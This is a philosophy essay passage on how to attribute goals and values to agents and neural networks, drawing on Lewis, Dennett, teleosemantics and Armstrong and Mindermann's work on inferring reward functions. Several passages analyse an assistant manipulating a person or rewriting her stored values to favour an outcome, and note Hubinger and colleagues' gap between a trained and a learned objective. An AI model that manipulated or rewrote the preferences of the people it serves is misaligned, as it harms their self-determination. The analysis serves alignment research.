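To get from account A to account B, we multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + u/4, where u is its utility in A, and divide its utility by the same factor. As long as every utility in A is above −4, the new probabilities still add up correctly and every preference stays the same. Yet Karla thinks the Copenhagen proposition is more likely than the London one in A, and less likely in B.

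This gap is real, but much smaller than the one in Theorem 1. Dividing by a positive number never turns something Karla welcomes into something she dreads, so the accounts disagree about the strength of her attitudes but not their direction. The argument also relies on her preferences alone. Elliott objects to reading Lewis as deriving attitudes only from behaviour and evidence, because Lewis took beliefs and desires to be inner states that cause behaviour. If Karla's brain stored probabilities separately from values, a researcher might be able to tell A from B by examining it.

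Lewis did not assume that each belief or desire is a separate internal state. He thought common sense offers little guidance on how a person's whole system of beliefs and desires divides into smaller states, and he preferred to assign content to the whole. This approach suits agents whose goal is spread over many parts. It is less encouraging for what *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* calls *thought logging*, the long-term aim of building a system that records all of an AI's most relevant attitudes over time. A log needs separate entries, and Lewis's principles do not guarantee that an agent has separate states to record.

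Lewis was nevertheless confident that the constraints would not leave two perfect but conflicting solutions. If someone proved that they did, he wrote, this would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this his credo, and it does not argue for the claim. Armstrong and Mindermann could accept that more constraints are needed. The disagreement is over whether our shared concepts of belief and desire already contain enough of them.

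### Charity towards an agent known to be biased

Lewis begins by assuming that people are rational, but he says common sense expects only a "modicum" of rationality. Someone can misjudge risks, break resolutions and still be more rational than not, so the assumption leaves room for the systematic irrationality that interested Armstrong and Mindermann. On Lewis's view, we don't need evidence of Karl's rationality before we interpret him charitably, because a system that made no sense at all would have no beliefs or desires for us to misinterpret.

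This justifies charity towards an agent as a whole, but it doesn't tell us which of the agent's actions are mistakes. When a random number raises the price that someone will pay for wine, Charity is a reason to treat the higher price as an error, while Rationalization is a reason to treat it as a reflection of what he wants. The same conflict arises with the smoker, who smokes whenever she is stressed, although we think she ought to want her health. Lewis recognised that when no interpretation satisfies every principle, different ways of balancing the principles give different answers, and he mentioned the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. He accepted that there may be no fact about what the person wants in such cases, which are often the ones where a friend would most like to know.

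Lewis did have an answer for one sort of biased agent. His *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) describes a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. A factory defect in one machine gives this state unusual causes and effects. We would still say that it stores that number, because of what the state does in other calculators of the same model. Similarly, Karl might want fame because he is in the state that normally makes humans pursue fame, even if it makes him hide. So an agent can systematically fail to get what it wants after all, as long as such failure is rare among agents of its kind.

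Comparing an individual with what is normal for its kind can't reveal a bias that nearly all humans share, because that bias is itself normal for humans. It is also unclear what kind a neural network belongs to. Exact copies share all its peculiarities, and networks trained from different random starting weights may have no matching states to compare. Lewis allowed that even humans might differ so much in their hardware that each person would have to be interpreted alone.

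The part of Charity about desires is the hardest to justify for an AI. Under Charity, a researcher who finds that a system represents a war should call this a belief or a fear before she calls it a goal, because we don't want wars. But she may be inspecting the system precisely because its goals might be bad. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that even among humans, three interpreters with different beliefs and desires would each interpret Karla charitably and reach different results. The researcher would do better to rely on Rationalization and on Charity about beliefs, which were enough to determine the direction of Alice's wants.

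### Whether any object can have the role

Calling something a goal because of its functional role tells us little if almost anything has that role. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1980s that every ordinary physical object implements every *finite automaton*, a simple abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him contained some pattern of moving molecules with the same structure as WordStar, a word-processing program.

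Putnam's construction works roughly as follows. A rock warms up over a morning and never returns to exactly the same physical state. We label its state at nine o'clock "wants the hammer", its state at ten "goes to the garage" and its state at eleven "has the hammer". Under these labels, the rock has gone through the same sequence of states as a robot that fetches a hammer.

David Chalmers, who also wrote *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, answered that a system implements a program only if it would also have made the right transitions from states that it never entered. If the robot had wanted a cup, it would have gone to the kitchen, but nothing similar is true of the rock. Chalmers also required the system's state to divide into parts that correspond to the parts of the program's state. The robot can change its target while staying in the same room, so its target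 and its location must correspond to separate physical features.

This answer is convincing for rocks and walls but less complete for neural networks. Even if a network responds correctly to every interchange intervention, that proves little when the alignment map is unrestricted. Causal structure also can't determine whether a store represents reward or cost, because both readings have the same structure. A functionalist has to connect the structure to the outside world, for example by requiring that a desire for the hammer usually leads to getting the hammer.

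### Goals as patterns

Daniel Dennett thought we can attribute goals to a system without finding an inner state that plays the role of a goal. When a system is too complicated to predict from its physics or its design, we take what he called the *intentional stance*. We treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and wants. If the predictions succeed, the system has beliefs and goals in the only sense Dennett thought we needed.

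Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A measurement would only show how well a chosen model fits the system. Their example is a mouse in a maze with no cheese. No route is better than any other for getting cheese, so wandering at random is as good as the best cheese-seeking strategy, and an observer can't distinguish the two.

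Dennett held that the patterns we see from the intentional stance are real, because someone who ignored them would miss good predictions. If we say that a robot wants to reach the garage, we predict that it will look for another way when someone closes a door, a prediction that could turn out to be false. But this defence doesn't rule out the reversed reading, which makes exactly the same predictions. We exclude that reading by taking the intentional stance, which assumes from the start that the system is rational.

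Rajcic and Søgaard also object that goals have no definite boundaries. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or only relief from hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. Experiments can settle some of these questions, for example by replacing the cheese with bread or feeding the mouse beforehand. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but that is also true of human goals, and we can still know that the mouse wants food.

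Their objection from *multiple realizability* is that different systems, and even different algorithms within one system, can pursue the same goal in radically different ways. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to recognise a goal from the pattern of weights or activations that encodes it. Functionalism avoids the problem because it defines a goal by its role, which different mechanisms can share. Some of those mechanisms may have no part that looks like a target. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study in which mice represented their progress through a task instead of its goal. A functionalist could still say that the mice had a goal, but a researcher searching their brains for a representation of it might not find one.

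### Surroundings and history

Their remaining objection is that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the agent. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Similarly, an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, whether or not she knows they are the same.

Lewis dealt with such cases by separating what is in the head from what is not. In his postscripts he discusses Pierre, who has heard of a pretty city called Londres, and so believes that London is pretty. If Bristol had been the city called Londres, Pierre's brain could have been exactly the same, but his belief would have been about Bristol. By the same reasoning, we can learn from the mouse's brain that it seeks something yellow, and from its surroundings that the yellow thing is cheese. This makes the objection less damaging, but also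 means that complete knowledge of the mechanism would not always be enough to identify a goal as we ordinarily describe it.

*Teleosemantics* adds the agent's history. Philosophers such as Millikan and Fred Dretske hold that what a state represents depends on what evolution or learning shaped it to do. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood, since hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. Similarly, a state can have the function of getting an animal to food even when it leads the animal into a trap.

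For a trained network, this history is unusually easy to inspect, because researchers can record every training example and every change to the weights. It also provides evidence about the goal's sign, meaning whether the robot seeks or avoids the garage. If training strengthened a component because it brought the robot to the garage, then the component's function is to bring the robot there. This holds whether the programmer wrote the training signal as a reward to increase or a loss to reduce, because both strengthen the same behaviour. So we can rule out the interpretation that the robot wants to avoid the garage and always fails, without first assuming that the robot is rational.

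But we have to assume that the agent wants what training shaped a component to do, and this is often doubtful. Humans evolved a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, but someone who puts sweetener in her tea wants the sweetness, not the calories. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's own objective from the one its developers trained it on, which allows for the same gap in networks.

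History can also be ambiguous. Philosophers have long argued over whether a frog's brain represents flies or small dark moving things, since for the frog's ancestors these were nearly always the same. The maze network has the same problem, because its training rewarded going towards the corner as well as towards the cheese.

Teleosemantics also implies that we cannot tell whether a network has a goal by examining its mechanism without knowing where it came from. Suppose a random-number generator happened to produce exactly the same weights as the trained maze network. The two networks would make the same computations and take the same routes, but on this theory only the trained one would represent anything, because only its states have a history of being useful.

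## When the remaining assumptions are normative

Applying any account of goals to a network requires bridging assumptions. These assumptions fall into three groups, which differ in what could show them to be wrong.

*Empirical* assumptions are about how the mechanism works. For example, a researcher may assume that the network encodes the position of its target linearly. She can test this by building a known algorithm into another network and checking whether linear maps recover the algorithm.

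*Conceptual* assumptions are about which role makes a state a goal or a preference. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz gives the example of a diner who thinks the menu offers only eggplant and Xi'an noodles, and leans slightly towards the eggplant. Then she notices Lanzhou noodles, which she has always liked less than Xi'an noodles, and now she leans towards the Xi'an noodles. Experiments often find this pattern, although a dish she won't order apparently shouldn't change how she ranks the other two.

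Aronowitz describes a model that explains the change and can be interpreted in two ways. The diner has stored values for the dishes but can only take noisy samples of them. Seeing that the Xi'an noodles easily beat the Lanzhou noodles gives her a hint that the Xi'an noodles are good. On one interpretation, the stored values are her preferences, so she preferred the Xi'an noodles all along and the longer menu helped her realise it. On the other, her preferences are her dispositions to draw particular samples, which are more complicated than any fixed ranking of the dishes. Both interpretations predict the same orders, but a friend who orders for her from the short menu should choose the noodles on the first and presumably the eggplant on the second.

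Inspecting her brain might show whether it stores such values. If it does, further inspection won't show whether her preferences are the stored values or the dispositions. We can only ask which definition fits the clear cases and is more useful for explaining what people do.

*Normative* assumptions specify which of an agent's goals count as its values and which of its departures from them count as mistakes. One example is the assumption that a smoker's regret reveals her values better than her craving does. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* lists several kinds of evidence that might bear on such questions, including regret, people's statements about their values and how they categorise their own emotions. Edelman proposes interview questions to find out whether a choice expressed someone's values. Armstrong is fairly sure that neuroscience could show that people are sincere when they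 call the anchoring effect a bias, though he admits that this is close to science fiction for now. Sincerity is an empirical matter, but to conclude that the effect is a mistake, we also have to assume that people's sincere judgements about themselves take precedence over their behaviour.

The assumption that an agent does not systematically undermine its own goals is hard to classify. Lewis would call it conceptual, because it is part of what it means to have desires, while Armstrong and Mindermann would call it normative. On either view, we can't establish it by observing the agent.

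### Predicting an agent and helping it

How much these assumptions matter depends on what we want to do with the goal we find. If we fully understand the mechanism and only want to predict what the agent will do, we can choose any label that fits, because all such labels give the same predictions, but if we want to help the agent, a wrong label can be disastrous.

Suppose a traveller's flight is cancelled, and she can go home by train or spend the night at the airport. Her brain stores the value 8 for going home and 1 for staying at the airport, and she chooses the option with the larger value. An assistant reads these values, infers a reward function and arranges whatever scores highest on it.

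| How the assistant reads the numbers | Reward for home | Reward for the airport | Prediction of her own choice | What the assistant arranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As rewards, which she maximises | 8 | 1 | Home | Home |
| As costs, with a planner that picks the lowest reward | −8 | −1 | Home | The airport |

If she does want to go home, the second reading reverses the signs of both her reward function and her planner, and the two errors cancel in the prediction. But the assistant uses only the reward function and replaces her planner with its own competent one, so the remaining error gives her the worst available result. The same would happen with a hundred outcomes, because a reversed reward function ranks the worst one first.

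The assistant could toss a coin, which on average would lose half the difference between the two outcomes, in line with the regret bound. But it does better with even a weak assumption about the sign. If it gives the first reading a probability of q, the expected reward is 8(2q − 1) for home and 2q − 1 for the airport. Home is therefore better whenever q is greater than a half, which means the assistant only has to think that she more likely than not pursues what she wants. It can't learn even this from the store.

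The assistant could also avoid the question by doing whatever the traveller would have done. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers often prefer to learn a reward function because a system may have to outperform the human or work in a new environment. If the traveller tends to book the wrong train when she is tired, an assistant that copies her will book it too. An assistant can do better only if it treats that booking as a mistake.

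### When the helper can change the agent

An assistant may also be able to change what someone pursues. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. In their model, every state records whether the system has manipulated the person. The person's policy covers both cases, so an observer who knows the policy already knows how the person would act after being manipulated.

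Three of the decompositions they consider fit her policy. In the first, she is rational throughout, but her reward function is "twisted" so that it favours one thing before the manipulation and another after it. In the second, she has the same twisted reward function but stops being rational, and the manipulation happens to make her do what maximises that reward function. In the third, she wants the same thing throughout, and the manipulation makes her act against it. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system *overrides* someone's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her policy leads to high regret. By this definition, the same advert overrides her reward function in the third decomposition but not in the first.

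A system might manipulate her even if it thinks the twisted reward function is very unlikely. Suppose it gives that function a probability of 1%, and she would score 0.500 if left alone, whichever function is right. The system could give her a new aim that is very easy to achieve. She would then score 1 if the twisted function is right and, say, 0.497 if it is wrong. The expected score is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.497, or about 0.502, so the system manipulates her. If she is less than fully rational, the system has a simpler reason to take over: it could make her pursue her own reward function perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument that a robot should not blindly obey an irrational human. They admit that their formalism does not capture mental integrity or self-determination.

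Finding the goal inside the agent makes this problem worse. An assistant that can write to the traveller's store could change the numbers to 1 for home and 8 for the airport, then leave her where she is. She would now choose the airport herself. We would say the assistant had wronged her, but this assumes her values are the ones she had before the change. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that preferences generally develop through interaction, especially with technology that adapts to its users. If so, there may be no earlier set of preferences that formed without outside influence.

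### From a goal to a value

Even if nobody interferes with an agent, it may have several goals that depend on the context, as the maze network apparently did. Armstrong's example is a person who eats when she is hungry. She could be described as having a preference for eating that comes and goes with hunger, or a constant preference for eating when hungry. He concludes that there is no clear line between preferences that depend on observations and those that don't.

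This matters when the contexts conflict. Suppose a man wants every morning to skip dessert that evening, but every evening he wants dessert. Someone who inspected his brain could find both targets and learn what triggers each. But an assistant that has to order his dinner at noon also needs to know which target to follow, and the targets and their triggers don't determine that.

Some behaviour comes from habits or cravings. In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a participant said we would have to decide how far reflexes embody values. Armstrong replied that he does not think they do at all, but that people's attitudes towards their own reflexes are valid *meta-preferences* (preferences about what to prefer). On this view, if the smoker reaches for the packet out of habit, her annoyance with the habit, rather than the habit itself, is evidence about her values.

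Her craving is a harder case, because for a moment she may judge that smoking would be better. Armstrong calls such a judgement, made within a person's own model of a situation, a *proto-preference*. He is very reluctant to discard any proto-preference, so on his approach her craving would keep a very low weight even if her meta-preferences would normally overrule it. A brain scan might measure how strong the craving is, but not how much weight it should get.

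She might also reject the craving after thinking about it. The participant suggested roughly defining someone's values as what we would conclude they are after a lot of time and information. The participant therefore rejected any AI that would act on people's current models of one another, since those models may rest on bad information or incoherent philosophy. Armstrong shares the fear that relying on current proto-preferences could prevent moral improvement. But the results of reflection depend on how people reflect. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which people judged which answer to a decision problem was rational. Some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers. If a different argument might have led them to a different answer, we have to decide which process of reflection reveals their values.

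Economists have a similar dispute. When people depart from the standard theory of rational choice, economists often treat the departures as mistakes and reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the practice without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which is about whether a person's attitudes fit together and not how she reasons.

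Examining the diner's brain could help with part of this dispute. Her stored values would be rather like an inner rational agent, and whether her brain contains something of that kind is a factual question. But if we found them, we would still have to decide whether they should take priority over what she orders, and if we didn't, a defender of structural rationality could still call some of her orders mistakes.

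### An AI whose goal we only want to know

An engineer who examines an AI system before its release may only want to know what it will do. She will make bad predictions if she finds the maze network's attraction to the cheese but misses its attraction to the corner. She therefore needs a complete list of the targets and what triggers them, but she doesn't have to decide which one is the network's real goal.

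The difference between a craving and a value doesn't matter to her either, since an impulse that the system would reject on reflection can still lead it to do something dangerous. Reflection matters to her only if the system actually reflects and then behaves differently, which is an empirical question. The sign reversal doesn't affect her purposes, because it doesn't change what the system will do.

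Suppose a chess program gives up winning positions to keep its bishops. It may value bishops for their own sake, or its goal may be to win and it overestimates how much bishops help. An opponent can exploit the behavior in the same way under either explanation. A programmer fixing the program doesn't have to choose between them either, because she wants it to win and can correct whatever stops it from winning.

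We need to know which of an agent's goals are its values only when those values have some authority over what we should do. People's values usually do, and an AI's might if it had interests that deserved consideration. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that even human preferences are not normatively basic. If so, an assistant with a perfect record of someone's preferences would still need a further standard to decide what to do for her.

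### Assumptions that people share

Armstrong describes learning human values as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". His theorem implies that for any Alice who loves money, there could be an Alice who loves Bob and acts identically in every situation. He considers the second Alice a perfectly plausible agent, but not a human one according to our models of what humans are like. Those models are similar from one person to the next. For example, people agree far more often than chance about whether someone is angry or whether drink is impairing their judgement. Armstrong therefore proposes extracting the normative assumptions that people already make instead of deriving them from first principles.

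The participant who raised the point about reflexes objected that this is no easier than extracting the values themselves, because how a person infers other people's preferences is as hard to identify as her own preferences. Armstrong agreed that it is no easier, but he thinks both are possible. He also sees an advantage in starting with the assumptions, because once we have them we can learn any human's values, which we can't do from one person's values alone.

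Armstrong goes further and says that these assumptions are part of a definition of human values. If so, people can't all be wrong about them, which seems too strong. If everyone in a village thinks a deaf man is rude for not answering them, their agreement doesn't make him rude. Armstrong could reply that the villagers' own assumptions would lead them to the right answer once they learned that the man was deaf. This reply works well for errors of fact but less well for the smoker, since two friends might know everything about her and still disagree about whether the craving or the regret should count.

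Armstrong's *Normative assumptions need not be complex* gives an example of an assumption about mechanisms, a rule that searches an agent's code for two components. The first turns a history of events into a number. The second takes the first component and a history and returns an action. The rule also checks that the agent chooses its actions by running the second component on the first. If all this holds, the rule returns the first component as the reward function. Otherwise, it returns a reward of zero everywhere. No rule can check these conditions for every possible program, but this one can for many, including some far more complicated than the rule itself.

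So a simple assumption can pick out a complex reward function, and an observer who can read the code is in a much better position than one who sees only behaviour. But Armstrong still counts the rule as a normative assumption. As he states it, the rule also makes the errors we would expect from the earlier examples. It doesn't check whether the second component favours high numbers or low ones, so if a program stores costs and picks the smallest, the rule returns the costs as rewards. For the chess network, it would return the scores of the moves, which is the greedy reading. We could add conditions to exclude both results, but these would be further assumptions.

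Armstrong says the rule would return zero for a human brain. He wants a more complicated rule that extracts reasonable values from humans. He says it doesn't matter what that rule does with other agents, so we can build in assumptions about how humans work. Because of those assumptions, its success with humans would be little evidence that it gives the right answer for a neural network.

### The optimistic and pessimistic scenarios

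In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong explains how his optimistic and pessimistic scenarios could come about. In the optimistic scenario, people label a few examples, such as "the anchoring effect in this experiment is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational", and an algorithm generalises to categories that closely match what we mean by preferences, beliefs and biases. The labels contain little information, but they allow the algorithm to learn from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels. Without the labels, these texts would just be more behaviour to explain. One simple explanation of a psychology paper is that its author is perfectly rational and wanted to write those words. This explanation doesn't require the paper's claims to be true, just as we can explain why a dishonest politician gave a speech without believing it.

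In the pessimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are not enough. The anchoring bias resembles a taste, but Armstrong thinks racial bias and hindsight bias are quite different from it and from each other. The brain also reuses its parts; moral feelings about purity, for example, draw on disgust. The algorithm's categories would then match ours on the labelled examples but go wrong elsewhere. Greater intelligence would not solve this, because even an ideal learner misclassifies images if its training examples don't resolve the ambiguous cases. People's own theory of mind may be just as entangled with the rest of the brain, in which case an algorithm would need a theory of mind to find it.

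Since Armstrong wrote this in 2020, language models have learned to discuss preferences and biases much as people do, largely from human writing. This is some evidence for the optimistic scenario, but the pessimistic scenario also allows success in familiar cases. The harder tests are agents unlike people and cases where people disagree, and we learn little about either from conversation about ordinary human motives.

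Sammy Martin, replying to the post, suggested a way to reduce the number of labels needed. People often approve of something different from what they do. For instance, their choices give less weight to the future than their stated preferences do. Martin proposed treating what people do and what they approve of as two outputs of the same beliefs and preferences, so that any difference between them must come from bias.

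This would help, but the theorem still applies because the agent's answers about what it approves of are also part of its policy. We have to assume that the same preferences shape both its actions and its answers. If we have access to the mechanism, we can partly test this by changing an internal state and seeing whether both change. If a state affects only the actions, Martin's proposal implies that it is a bias. But it could instead be a taste that the agent is embarrassed to admit, in which case the bias is in its answers. The test also can't distinguish a preference from a bias that affects actions and answers equally.

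### Whether anything special is missing

A commenter on Armstrong's post about levels of access replied that every model of an agent exists in some observer's mind, even one that only marks the boundary between the agent and its environment. On this view, labelling a module "preferences" involves the same difficulty as matching any model to reality, and nothing special is missing.

This argument is largely right about empirical assumptions. Researchers who disagree about how a network encodes information can test each other's maps on new inputs, as in any science. The argument is also a good reply to someone who thinks a label must be arbitrary because a person chose it. A map that works may be enough for prediction.

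But a wrong map usually leads to a surprise. If it shows a bridge that isn't there, we find out when we reach the river. Both readings of the traveller's store correctly predict what she will do, yet her assistant should do opposite things depending on which is right. She might complain when she found herself at the airport, but on the reversed reading a complaint could be another way of working against what she wants. We therefore need a further assumption to use the map to help her, though it may be only the ordinary one that people who complain are unhappy.

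*Goodhart* suggests that such assumptions might come from learning how humans want others to model them. It views humans as physical systems with no fixed set of preferences, so anyone who infers their preferences has to choose a model of them. Learning this model from people gives them some authority over how they are interpreted, which seems right when the purpose is to help them. But how someone wants to be modeled is itself one of her preferences, so we need a rough interpretation of her before we can understand her answers. Her answers can correct the details if that interpretation is roughly right, but an interpretation that mistakes what she wants for what she wants to avoid will misread her answers too.
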